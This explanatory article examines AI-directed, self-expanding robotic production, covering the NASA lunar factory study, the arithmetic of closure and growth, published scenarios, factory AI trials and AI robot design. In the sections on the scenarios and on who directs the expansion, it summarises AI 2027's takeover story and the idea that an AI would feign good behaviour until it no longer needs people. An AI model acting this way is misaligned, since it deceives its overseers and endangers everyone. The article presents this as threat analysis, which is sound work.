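# Self-expanding robotic production directed by AI: how it would work, how fast it could grow, and what limits robot manufacturing

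## What self-expanding production means

Self-expanding production means machines and factories together making more of the same machines and factories, with little or no human labour. Nobody has built such a system. Ordinary industry does part of this, since steelworks supply steel for new steelworks and machine tools cut parts for other machine tools. But it needs workers, and their number grows slowly, so a country that reinvested everything it made would soon have more machines than people to operate them. If robots and AI systems could do the work instead, factories could produce their own labour, and the number of workers would no longer limit growth.

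Mathematicians took up the idea of self-expanding production in the 1940s, and space engineers did so in 1980. People who forecast the effects of advanced AI returned to it in 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) has a section on "the industrial explosion", meaning rapid, compounding growth of physical production once robots can make robots. Recent claims about the speed of this growth are calculations from assumptions, because no working system exists to measure.

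Discussions of self-expanding production rely mainly on two quantities, closure and doubling time. Closure is the share of a production system's parts, materials, energy and control that the system supplies itself. Doubling time is how long a stock of machines, or a yearly output, takes to double. A stock that grows continuously at a rate *g* multiplies by e^(*gt*) in *t* years, so its doubling time is 0.693/*g*, or about seven years at 10% a year and a little over eight months at 100% a year.

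### The unit that copies itself

A robot arm contains motors wound with copper, gearboxes of hardened steel, cast housings and control chips. Each of those parts needs its own machines, which in turn depend on smelters, mines, power stations and trucks. None of these can reproduce itself alone, but all of them together might, if nothing needed is missing. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly describes an array of machines spread over many factories, each producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines.

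*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA study, gives a condition for such a list to end. Making each part on the list requires, on average, *r* new parts not yet on it. If *r* is one or more, the list grows forever and no finite system can copy itself. If *r* is below one, the list settles at 1/(1 − *r*) times its original length, which is twice as long at *r* = 0.5 and ten times as long at *r* = 0.9. The world economy shows that a finite list exists, since human industry makes all its own machines. The NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

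How impressive a claim of self-copying is depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The team imagined a robot that "reproduces" just by putting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. A plant where robots assemble other robots from bought-in motors, gearboxes and chips is a less extreme example. It may save much labour, but its closure is low because it doesn't make those parts itself.

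### From von Neumann to a factory on the Moon

John von Neumann, the mathematician whose design underlies most computers, was the first to work seriously on machine reproduction. He faced an old objection that a machine would need a complete description of itself to make a copy. Because that description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

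His informal "kinematic" model, as Freitas and Gilbreath recount it, avoids this problem by using the description in two ways, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. A machine sits in a sea of spare parts and carries its instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the part is listed on the tape, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts in the right order. When the new body is finished, the machine copies the tape into it and switches it on. The machine copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape has to describe only the body, which avoids the regress. Von Neumann later built a rigorous version on a grid of cells with 29 possible states each, and proved that a pattern on the grid could carry out any computation, construct any pattern in a broad class, and reproduce.

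The proof answers the logical objection but not the industrial one, because the kinematic machine does not have to make its own parts, which are fairly complicated.

In the summer of 1980, a team at a ten-week NASA workshop at the University of Santa Clara (NASA, 1980) tried to design a factory that could copy itself without a supply of ready-made parts. Its 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon and use lunar soil and sunlight. Five paving robots would lay a platform, and other machines would put up a canopy of solar cells and then the factory's sectors, beginning with chemical processing. After a year the seed would cover a disc 120 metres across. It would then produce 100 tons a year of the materials it was made of, enough for one copy of itself. The estimates were rough, with totals ranging from about 63 to 146 tons for the seed's mass and from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts for its power.

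If each factory builds only its own copy, there are 512 seed-equivalents after ten working years, and together they produce 51,200 tons a year. If every machine instead helps build the next unit as soon as the machine is finished, there are about 12,400 units, producing 1.2 million tons a year. The team's best-known claim, about a million tons a year after ten years, assumes this cooperation. In the team's table, ten working years take twenty calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered plant on the Moon is in darkness half the time.

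Lack of space can also slow growth. Taneja and Walsh, two members of the study, pointed out that factories packed side by side on a plain soon enclose one another. An enclosed factory has no room for a copy, so growth becomes quadratic. The rest of the team replied that roads and supply channels through the complex could keep the inner factories useful. That is reasonable, but it would use part of the new capacity for transport.

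### Kinds of closure

The NASA study's lasting contribution is its account of closure. Matter closure means that the system can process and shape all the materials it is made of. Energy closure means that it generates enough power in the right form. Information closure means that it controls every process without outside help. A lunar factory that people control by radio from Earth has only partial information closure.

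For each kind of part, the team then asked whether the system could make it at all, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. A factory that makes perfect bearings at half the rate it uses them up passes the first test but will still eventually stop. Filling a gap usually means adding a machine, whose own parts may create further gaps, so the team expected designers to repeat this process many times.

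The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own mass. For full closure, a design that used only 18 chemical elements needed 45 kilograms of soil, while one that used 84 elements, in a mix based on United States industry, needed 2,984. In every case they examined, 2 to 14 kilograms were enough to reach 90% closure. Nearly all the soil needed for full closure was processed to obtain traces of rare elements. The team thought it might be sensible to stop at 90 to 95% and ship the remaining "vitamin parts" (microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments) from Earth. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put the attainable share at 90 to 96%, though for factories that made other products and did not copy themselves.

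These percentages are by mass, and the soil calculation covers only chemical elements. A factory that has all the silicon, copper and boron in a microchip is still far from being able to make one.

Later designs started more modestly. The plan in *Bootstrapping Space Industry* begins with remotely operated equipment that cannot copy itself and works towards full closure over about 20 years, with as little as 12 tons landed on the Moon. The modelled result ranges from 156 tons of equipment with 60 humanoid robots to 40,000 tons with as many as 100,000, which suggests that such models are sensitive to their assumptions. An article on the NASA team's study, *Advanced automation for space missions*, set the horizon for the technology at the end of the twentieth century, but no lunar factory of any kind exists today.

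On Earth, the best-known case of partial closure is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began at the University of Bath in 2005. A RepRap prints many of its own plastic parts, but its owner buys the motors, electronics, metal rods and plastic filament and assembles the machine by hand. Hobbyists built large numbers of them, but each new printer still depended on outside factories for its motors and chips and on someone's spare time for its assembly.

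### What 95% closure does to growth

The few percent of its mass that a system can't make itself matter because the supply of those parts has to grow as fast as the system does. Suppose a 100-ton system could double every year and makes 95% of its own mass. In the first year it adds 100 tons of machinery, including 5 tons of imported parts. In the second year it adds 200 tons, of which 10 are imported. By the tenth year it has to import 2,560 tons.

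If imports stay at 5 tons a year and each imported ton permits 20 tons of new machinery, the system can add only 100 tons a year. After ten years it weighs 1,100 tons, compared with 102,400 tons if imports were unlimited. Growth is now linear instead of exponential. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, growth stops when the system reaches 1,000 tons, because replacements then use all the imports. If imports grow by 3% a year, the system also grows by 3% a year in the long run, however capable its robots are.

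A system with closure *c* that receives *V* tons of imports a year can build at most *V*/(1 − *c*) tons a year. Raising closure from 95% to 99% increases the multiplier from 20 to 100, so the same imports support up to five times as much production. But unless closure reaches 100%, production still can't grow faster in the long run than the supply of imports.

On Earth, it may be a long time before suppliers limit a young robot industry's growth. The industry can sell its products and buy chips or bearings from much larger companies, and it can grow much faster than they do while its orders are a small part of their business. Once its orders become large, their growth limits its own. Mass is also a poor guide to which imports will cause problems, since the 5% the industry doesn't make itself may well include the parts that take the longest to make and need the most elaborate factories.

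### Two published scenarios

The recent literature contains two main accounts of how such a system might come about. Forethought published one, which has three stages, on 21 May 2025. It called the account "a rough research note" and warned that its authors were less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human labour. Workers carry phones or other sensors so that an AI system can follow what they do and advise them in real time. The same data are used to reorganise whole factories and coordinate people on large projects. This needs no new robots, so Forethought expects it to come early. The gain might be large, perhaps tenfold, but it comes only once. Factories do not make human workers, so this stage is not yet self-expanding production as defined here.

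Production becomes self-expanding once robot factories run autonomously. Robots take over manual jobs step by step, until AI-directed machines can do every economic task, including making more such machines. Many of them might be humanoid at first, because most equipment is built for human bodies, and more specialised forms would follow. Forethought tentatively puts the early doubling time at around a year, an estimate that needs separate examination.

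The last stage, and by far the most speculative part of the note, is nanotechnology. Small things are quicker to build than large ones, and some bacteria double within hours, so Forethought expects designers to move to ever smaller machines. These machines would have to copy themselves quickly and, when instructed, build up to the full range of machines in a modern economy. Living things are the only evidence that this is possible, and they show only that fast self-copying occurs in nature, not that anyone could direct it to make turbines.

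In Forethought's scenario, machines take over the planning while people still do the physical work. In NASA's terms, information closure comes before matter closure. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) places the production of computer chips, which the NASA team had listed among the "vitamins" (parts that would have to be imported), last among the parts of AI development to be automated. Robots would have to mine the materials for chip factories, build the factories and run them. This step also has the longest delays, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

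The other account, *AI 2027* (2025), is a fictional month-by-month scenario with numerical estimates, published by AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The robot build-up comes late in the "race" ending, one of two. By mid-2028 a superintelligent AI system called Agent-5 is advising the United States government, and China has a counterpart. Each system persuades its own side that the other is preparing terrible weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones, waive the usual rules there and let the AI act as central planner. Displaced workers come for the high pay and take detailed instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones produce some consumer goods and weapons, but most of their output is further manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month.

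The zones are far from closed at that point, and the scenario depends on this. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note to *AI 2027* that trade matters most while the robot economy is young, because it can then buy from and cannibalise the whole human economy. Later it outgrows what people can sell it and has to find its own materials and energy. *AI 2027* therefore has the robot economy grow on imports first and reach closure afterwards, which the 95% example suggests is the faster order.

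The two AI systems then agree on a common successor, using a peace deal as cover. By early 2030, robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and the expansion continues into space.

The dates in *AI 2027* were never offered as a firm forecast. *AI 2027* calls its account much less grounded after 2026, and the robots arrive two years after that. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year for AGI when the scenario was published. AGI there means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The medians, the dates by which the forecasters gave AGI even odds, were later, with Daniel Kokotajlo's at 2028 and Eli Lifland's at 2031. By January 2026 these had slipped to the end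 of 2030 and the start of 2035.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's median dates for AGI back towards the present by about a year and a half, after AI coding progressed faster than they had expected. In August, AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again and judged that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. These newer forecasts assume that only technical difficulty slows AI down.

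All of these revisions concern AI that does mental work. The group has not published a separate new date for the robots in these updates, but a rough guess is around 2031. In *AI 2027*, production reaches a million robots a month about a year after superintelligence. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do not step in. The guess assumes that industry converts as fast as it does in *AI 2027*, where the conversion is very quick, and that assumption is at least as doubtful as the date of superintelligence.

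### Who directs the expansion

The same mines, plants and robots can serve quite different masters, and the literature does not always keep the cases apart.

In one version, firms or states direct the expansion for their own ends. Forethought lists the motives as relieving hunger and disease, providing material comfort for everyone, and developing military technology in competition with rival states. It worries that a country that led in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage if the expansion went fast. A handful of people could also end up in control. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, as AI Futures Project summarises it, the superintelligence is loyal to a committee of company leaders and officials, who end up with power over everybody else and happen to use it largely well.

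In the other version, AI systems direct the expansion for their own ends, as in the race ending. Forethought notes that many routes to an AI takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion could bring a takeover sooner.

An observer in 2028 would have trouble telling the versions apart. In the race ending, governments grant the permits, investors make fortunes and workers sign up willingly. Officials still hold formal authority over Agent-5, but they nearly always accept its advice. The NASA team treated replacing human managers as a separate matter from replacing human workers. Replacing top-level managers with computers was part of their final step towards full automation, and they thought people might always keep the decision about what to produce. In the race ending, people keep that decision only formally.

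As long as closure is incomplete and the network needs human technicians, miners or chip engineers, people can withhold their labour. An AI system with its own aims would therefore have reason to behave well until it no longer depended on people, as the systems in *AI 2027* do. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that no longer has this dependence. For a firm or government that controls its own machines, the last few percent of closure are mainly a question of cost and may never be worth paying for.

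## How an AI could direct workers and factories

Both published scenarios begin with AI systems doing the planning while people still do most of the physical work. In a factory, planning is a chain of decisions, from ordering parts to telling a worker what to do next. Planners, foremen, inspectors and maintenance staff make these decisions today, often with software. An AI system could make many of these decisions instead, but each one requires different data and can go wrong in different ways.

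### From the parts order to the earpiece

An AI system that orders parts would use current orders, past sales, stock levels and suppliers' delivery times to decide what to buy, how much and when. Better forecasts help some plants more than others. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, distinguish plants that make goods for stock, which rely heavily on forecasts, from plants that build to order. Build-to-order plants have less use for prediction because they keep little inventory and leave workers to deal with surprises as they come. Any forecast also goes wrong when customers or suppliers stop behaving as they did in the past.

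Scheduling assigns each job to a machine and a time, given the orders and the state of the plant. Conventional scheduling software handles fixed sequences reliably, but engineers have to foresee every disturbance and write a rule for it (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*). AI agents, here language models that can call software tools and act on the results, might cope with unforeseen disturbances. But if each machine has its own agent, the agents can make choices that each make sense for one machine but together make the plant run worse. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) lists this as a new failure mode of agent-run factories, along with chains of decisions that people find hard to trace.

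Machine settings have to change much faster. A control system takes readings of temperature, force or position and sets a new speed, pressure or path. Hitachi launched a platform in 2025 that analyses data from sensors and cameras across a factory and can alter operations in response, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* (2026). *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that could plan flexibly for a modular production system but could not react when conditions changed during a run. In a later version, the agents receive events from a digital twin, a simulation that follows the state of the real plant, and reply with control commands. But a language model can take seconds to respond, so ordinary controllers still have to make the corrections that a motor needs many times a second.

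An AI inspection system usually works from a picture of the part and decides whether to accept, rework or scrap it. McElheran and colleagues note that training such a system has a high upfront cost, which is then spread over every unit the plant makes. This favours long production runs. A workshop that makes ten of something may never collect enough pictures of defects to train on.

An AI system starts diagnosing a fault when what happened differs from what should have happened, and then decides whether to stop, repair or avoid the machine. Silent faults are particularly hard to diagnose because the machine's software signals success although nothing has moved. The AI system has to work out from other evidence that the signal is false.

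Finally, an AI could instruct people. In the first stage of Forethought's scenario, it receives video and audio from workers' cameras and microphones and advises each worker, for instance through an earpiece. The likely weaknesses are that a camera doesn't record how hard a fitter presses or how a bolt feels just before it strips, and that workers can misunderstand or ignore advice. Forethought expects human adaptability and regulation to affect how quickly this practice spreads.

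### A simulated factory run by language models

Köhle and colleagues, most of them at Siemens, tested much of this chain in a simulation of a small demonstration factory. Six stations around a hexagonal conveyor belt supply a plate, place up to five wooden blocks on it, inspect the result, remove the blocks if there is a defect, and deliver the finished product. The agents had to choose the route, operate the stations and, in one test, ask a human operator to refill an empty magazine.

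The researchers compared three arrangements. In one, a single agent controlled everything. In another, a coordinator gave orders to a separate agent at each station. In the third, the station agents sent messages to each other with nobody in charge. Each arrangement attempted nine challenges ten times. All three filled every order in the five simplest challenges, and they succeeded in at least nine runs out of ten when two orders were in progress at once. The silent faults and defective parts separated them:

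| Problem | Single agent | Coordinator | Agents without a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks at one assembly station are defective | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| A station signals that it has placed blocks but places none | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| The belt signals that it has moved the plate but has not | 40% | 100% | 50% |

Across all nine challenges, the coordinator succeeded in 87% of runs and the other two arrangements in 93%. The coordinator did best with the stuck belt because that fault involved only routing and coordination, and it soon sent the plate the other way round. But with the defective blocks, it usually went back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out, and never tried the second assembly station. The successes are impressive because nobody had programmed the agents to handle these faults, but no arrangement was reliable on all three faults.

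Two separate programs also helped the agents. Before each step, one gave them a status report with the location of every plate, and the other removed physically impossible actions from their options. Without the status report, the single agent's overall success rate fell from 93% to 88%, and its rate on the stuck belt halved to 20%. In a real plant, agents would also have to handle noisy sensors and communication delays.

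The language model was fairly small, though, and ran on a single workstation graphics card. Stronger models would probably do better. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since at commercial prices the computing would cost less than a cent for a simple order and about 26 cents for the worst of the endless loops. Köhle and colleagues suggest a more cautious use, in which agents write a production program, test it in simulation and hand it to an engineer for approval before it runs on real machines.

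### Agents in real firms

Writing programs for robots proved harder than that suggestion implies, at least at one firm. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) observed four programmers at AKE Technologies, which builds robotic systems for other manufacturers. Each had at least seven years' experience with the robot software. On two days, eight weeks apart, they did typical tasks such as reversing a robot's path, finding errors in a program and making a robot stack batteries. They used an AI agent for half the tasks on the first day and for the other half on the second, when one programmer was absent.

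With the agent, the programmers finished 3 of 12 tasks in time on the first day and 1 of 9 on the second. Without it, they finished 9 of 12 and 5 of 9. Their team leader also rated the programs they wrote without the agent as working better on average. The agent helped with only one kind of task, writing many nearly identical movement routines.

Part of the trouble was that the programmers asked the agent to make even trivial changes, such as adding a comma, and in the long conversations that followed it drifted away from correct solutions. The agent also had no access to the simulation in which programmers normally watch the robot move. Because customers' data had to stay on the firm's own server, the agent ran on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that was well behind the best models of late 2026. The trial included only four people and is weak evidence about what the best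 AI systems could do, but it is better evidence about what a firm with confidential data and one server can expect at first.

Companies that do use agents tend to limit how much they do without human involvement. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents in use across many industries and found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that people do most of the checking for 74%. By comparison, even the simplest order in the simulated factory took 18 tool calls.

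Companies report better results from large plants. At PepsiCo, Siemens deployed agents that propose changes to a plant, and a simulation tests the changes first. *Agent Manufacturing* reports that this raised throughput by 20% and cut capital spending by 10 to 15%. These are company figures, and it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the agents rather than from having a good simulation. Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory equipment, is piloting a plant in Singapore where production lines are meant to adjust themselves to disruptions.

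Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has also tried running a whole business, a café, and lost money, according to a 2026 Andon Labs article listed in Gwern Branwen's *'tech economics' directory*. One café is weak evidence, but most factory managers deal with more suppliers and products than a café manager does.

### The tenfold estimate

None of these results is close to the tenfold gain in physical output that Forethought expects from AI-directed human labour. Forethought gets this figure by multiplying three factors: workers who are twice as productive, organisations that are three times as productive, and twice as many manual workers. The product is twelve, which it rounds to "about 10X".

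For the first factor, Forethought notes that labourers in the United States earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and cites two studies of how much output varies between workers in the same kind of job. In one, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times the average, and in the other 1.9 times. If output follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 produces that much. Doubling output therefore requires AI advice that brings the average worker up to that level or provides methods that the best workers don't use. Some of the difference between workers surely comes from strength, dexterity and practice, which advice through an earpiece can't provide.

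The threefold gain from better-run firms comes from three papers on firm productivity, which imply that a firm two standard deviations above the mean produces 1.7 to 3.7 times as much as the average firm. Forethought uses two standard deviations here instead of three because AI without advanced robots can do little about a firm's old equipment.

Forethought reasons that AI will take over office work and that many former office workers will move to manual jobs, but it offers no data to show that the manual workforce would double. The new manual workers would need tools, machines and somewhere to work. A factory that doubles its staff but keeps the same machines will usually produce less than twice as much.

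The first two factors also overlap. Some firms are more productive because they employ better workers, so multiplying the gap between workers by the gap between firms counts part of the difference twice.

### How much of the gap between plants could AI close?

In the average American manufacturing industry in 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as one at the 25th, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project*, a set of statistics compiled with the Census Bureau. But having more machinery can raise a plant's output per hour even if the plant is no more efficient overall. For total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs combined, the corresponding ratio is about 1.7. Both measures use revenue, adjusted for general price changes in the industry, so a plant that can charge more than its rivals looks more productive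 even if it doesn't produce more.

Damon Binder, who has modelled how fast a fully automated American economy could grow, estimates a much smaller gain from the same statistics. He estimates that the 90th-percentile plant produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he assumes that AI could close only about a third of that gap. The average plant's output would then rise by roughly 12 to 15%, compared with Forethought's 200%. Outside manufacturing, he assumes a gain of 10%.

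Binder's figure of one third comes from *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019). The researchers worked with the Census Bureau on a compulsory survey of about 35,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and again in 2015. The survey asked, for example, how often managers track performance and whether they promote people on merit. Better management practices accounted for about 18% of the gap in total factor productivity between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Management, research spending, information technology and workers' education together accounted for 32.5%. Binder assumes that AI could substitute for all four, and he attributes the rest of the gap to pricing, location and errors in the data.

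The four factors could explain more than a third of the true variation in firms' total factor productivity, but that wouldn't make the gain any larger. Bloom and colleagues mention estimates that about half the measured variation is error, in which case the four factors could explain about two-thirds of the true variation. The true gap would then be only half as wide as the measured one, so two-thirds of it would still equal a third of the measured gap.

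Errors in the management scores matter more. In about 500 plants, two people filled in the survey separately, and their answers differed enough to suggest that nearly half the variation in scores was noise. This noise makes the link between management and productivity look weaker than it is, so the true contribution of management is probably larger than 18%. The survey shows only a correlation, but Bloom and colleagues cite an experiment in Indian factories in which better management caused large gains. Poorly managed plants in poorer countries might therefore gain more than Binder's American figures imply.

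A more basic objection is that AI could go beyond the best methods now in use and reorganise factories in ways that no existing plant has tried. The Economist reports that Siemens's electronics factory in Amberg makes about 20 times as much as when it opened in 1989, with roughly the same number of workers, so a tenfold gain per worker is possible. But Amberg's gain took more than three decades and many robots, and Forethought's estimate is meant to cover the period before robots do the work.

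A rough calculation shows how much the disagreement matters. If Forethought is right that there would be twice as many workers, each twice as productive, but the stock of machinery stays the same, effective labour quadruples. In a standard economic model in which labour has a weight of 60%, that raises output about 2.3 times. Adding Binder's 15% for better-run plants brings the total to about 2.6 times. This equals more than 30 years of growth at 3% a year, but it is only about a quarter of the tenfold estimate. It also still assumes both doublings, which are the factors with the thinnest evidence.

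### Why manufacturers hesitate

Factories that adopt AI may become less productive before they see even a modest gain. McElheran and colleagues studied Census data on American factories from 2017 and 2021, before language-model agents, when industrial AI mostly meant prediction and machine vision. At first, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of about 44%, but only for plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having people with the right skills. McElheran and colleagues don't consider that figure typical of digitally advanced firms.

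During the disruption, half-finished goods piled up, and plants bought more robots and shed workers. At older plants, about half the loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had previously worked. Early adopters that survived this period tended to grow faster afterwards, especially the younger ones. The newer AI systems may be easier to introduce, but the programmers at AKE Technologies also got less done at first.

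Those programmers complained that the agent saw only the code and not the real conditions around the robot. Much of what an experienced worker knows about a particular machine is tacit knowledge that isn't written in any manual or database. An AI system would have to learn it from sensors or by asking.

Small manufacturers interviewed in 2026 for a business-reporting site at the City University of New York worried more about money. Chris Albert, who manages a Florida boat-anchor maker with four machinists and three warehouse staff, sees no place for walking robots on his shop floor. Kyle Crum, president of a precision manufacturer in Wisconsin, complained that technology companies offer solutions that have little to do with manufacturers' problems.

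Small batches are also hard to automate, though AI might eventually make this easier. A conventional robot pays for itself by repeating one task thousands of times. The shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls hopes that AI-guided welding machines, which adjust to each part, will help with 10,000 jobs that it does only once. Trener Robotics, whose customers include small and mid-sized metal fabricators, sells software that lets people give robots tasks in plain English.

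Brett Conner of the Society of Manufacturing Engineers told CUNY that small and medium-sized firms always lag in adopting new technology. They also supply many of the parts and materials that larger companies use. A large plant directed by AI could therefore still have to wait for parts from a small supplier that schedules its work by hand.

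## How an AI could design robots

A robot's design covers its body, its actuators (the motors and gears that move its joints), its sensors and its controller (the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands). Software can design all of these by search. It proposes a design, scores it in simulation, changes it and tries again. People then build and test the best candidates.

The search is difficult because the body and the controller depend on each other. A longer leg needs a different gait, so a good leg can score badly when tested with a controller that suits the old leg. There are also too many designs to test them all. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a kit with 132 types of part allows about 10^68 assemblies of only 25 pieces.

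### One search, step by step

*Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (Boekel, Ding and Della Santina, 2026) describes a search for energy-saving legs for Dogger, a four-legged robot that weighs about 6.5 kilograms. Five numbers describe each design *d*. Three are the lengths of the leg segments, each between 70% and 130% of a standard length. The other two are the stiffness of a knee spring and the angle at which it engages. The aim is to minimise *J*(*d*) = *E*/*s*, the energy *E* that the robot uses divided by the distance *s* that it travels.

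In the first stage, the software trains one controller for all possible legs. It simulates up to 8,192 robots at once, each with random dimensions. The controller receives the five design numbers, the target walking speed, and the robot's tilt and joint angles, and returns a target angle for each joint. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, adjusts the controller to earn more reward, which depends on keeping to the target speed and moving smoothly, stably and efficiently. The software also randomly varies weight and friction and shoves the robots, so that the controller doesn't rely on details the simulation may get wrong.

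In the second stage, the controller stays fixed and the software searches for the best legs. It first calculates *J* for 100 random designs. Bayesian optimisation then uses these scores to estimate where better designs are likely to be and tests a new batch there. It updates the estimate with the results and repeats the process a set number of times. Every design faces the same simulated disturbances, so none scores better because it had easier ones. The researchers then print the winning legs and run the same controller on the real robot without retraining it.

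Training the controller takes between 15 minutes and two hours on one desktop graphics card. For an inspection walk, the simulation predicted that the chosen legs would use 12.6% less energy than mid-range legs without springs, and the real robot used 18.6% less. For carrying a two-kilogram load, the predicted saving was 34.0% and the measured saving was 35.7%. The simulation was a good guide to the real savings, but a competent engineer would probably have designed better legs than the mid-range ones, so the savings over an engineer's design would probably be smaller. People had also chosen the motors, the sensors and the number of legs beforehand.

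The result also depends on the method. An older evolutionary method with a different type of controller produced a design with quite different legs, which used 4% less energy on the inspection walk but did slightly worse with the load.

### Robots that software designed and people built

Other researchers have given software more freedom over the body. In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) started with a soft slab containing 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. Their software calculated how a small change to each hole and muscle would affect the robot's speed, then changed all of them at once. After ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, the slab had legs and moved half its length per second. The team cast the design in silicone by hand and drove it with compressed air. It moved faster than a robot with a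 random design, but only after the team dusted the floor with cornstarch to match the friction in the simulation.

*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes software that designs robots only by combining copies of one module, a jointed leg with its own motor, battery and processor. Up to five modules can fit together in hundreds of billions of ways. The team built three robots that the software had designed, and the robots walked over grass, gravel, sand and mud although they had trained only on flat simulated ground. Such designs could suit self-expanding production because a factory would have to make only one kind of module, but people still had to bolt the modules together.

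Software can also redesign just a few parts of a robot designed by people. Researchers at MIT had a generative model of the kind used to make images propose 500 shapes for the links of a jumping robot, according to *Researchers use diffusion models to design jumping robots*. They narrowed these to a dozen and tested them in simulation. MIT's *Using generative AI to help robots jump higher and land safely* reports that the printed robot jumped about two feet, 41% higher than a similar machine. The software found a link shape that stored more energy, whereas the researchers had thought of saving weight with thinner links, which break easily.

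Language models bring general engineering knowledge to the search. Nehme and colleagues asked four of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to design robots from toy-like bricks and motors. The robots had to cross ten obstacles, such as a wall, a rope and a seesaw, at three levels of difficulty. The models had 30 simulations per task and, if they failed, 30 more in which they could add one custom printed part. Random search and an evolutionary algorithm passed no task with 30 simulations. Opus 5.5 passed with its first idea in 57% of its runs, but a single answer from a model without any simulation almost never worked.

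The first simulator, which used public data about the parts, was badly wrong. It passed 15 designs, and none of them crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, frames sagged and gears came apart. One type of pin held less than a fifth of the load that the simulator assumed. Opus 5.5 then requested bench tests, compared videos of real runs with the simulation and corrected the simulator. With the corrected version, the four models together did much better:

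| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed in simulation | 98% | 70% | 48% |
| Of those designs, share that crossed the real course | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| Tasks that ended with a working robot (the first two rows multiplied) | 75% | 48% | 20% |

The models then used videos of the failures at the easy and medium levels to redesign the robots, which cut the number of failures from 18 to 5. The share of simulated successes that also worked in reality rose from 73% to 93%. Each new design was tested on the same course where the old one had failed, so the 93% includes designs that worked only after a repair.

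Designing one robot for several tasks was much harder. Every model could design separate robots for at least nine of the ten easy obstacles, but when one robot had to cross all ten, the real machines crossed between two and six. The survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) finds that most methods optimise one robot for one task, but a robot meant to replace a factory worker can't be so specialised. The choice of sensors is also largely untested, because Dogger's sensors were fixed and the brick robots only ran a timed list of motor commands.

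### Writing the files

A language model works with text, so the robot's design must be written out. *RoboMoRe* (2025) gives a model a simulator's description of a robot, with some of the values for its body left blank for the model to fill in. The model also writes the reward function, the code that scores the robot's behaviour during training. *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) has language models design robots that bend along their whole length, like an elephant's trunk, with up to eight rounds of refinement for each concept.

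Industrial parts need more exact files, which engineers make with computer-aided design (CAD) software. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on writing CAD code for real factory parts from descriptions, drawings or pictures. GPT-5.5's code produced a usable file for 93% of the parts, but the surfaces scored only 0.14 for overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure is strict, but the models did often leave out fine details or misplace components of an assembly.

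*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-6 Astra on cases from engineering practice. All 12 designs it made from written descriptions met the listed requirements, but some had gaps or missing connections, which the requirements didn't cover. When it worked from drawings of products with several parts, the parts it produced fitted together in only one of three cases.

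It also rebuilt 11 existing models as editable ones, in which changing one dimension should update everything that depends on it. Only four were valid and survived all ten test changes. In one failure, making a housing deeper closed up its holes. This weakness would matter in a factory that keeps improving its robots, because most of the design work there would be changing existing parts.

### Designing something that a factory can make

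A correct drawing can still describe a part that is too expensive to make. One reason is tolerance, the amount by which a dimension may differ from the drawing. In aerospace and energy, tolerances can be as tight as ±5 micrometres, according to *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025). Tighter tolerances usually require slower cutting and more inspection, so a good designer specifies them only where parts must fit closely.

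The cutting tool also has to reach the surface. A cutter has a limited length and sits in a much wider holder, so it may not reach the bottom of a deep, narrow pocket. A fixture has to hold the part firmly without covering the places to be cut. Turning the part over and clamping it again takes time and can introduce errors.

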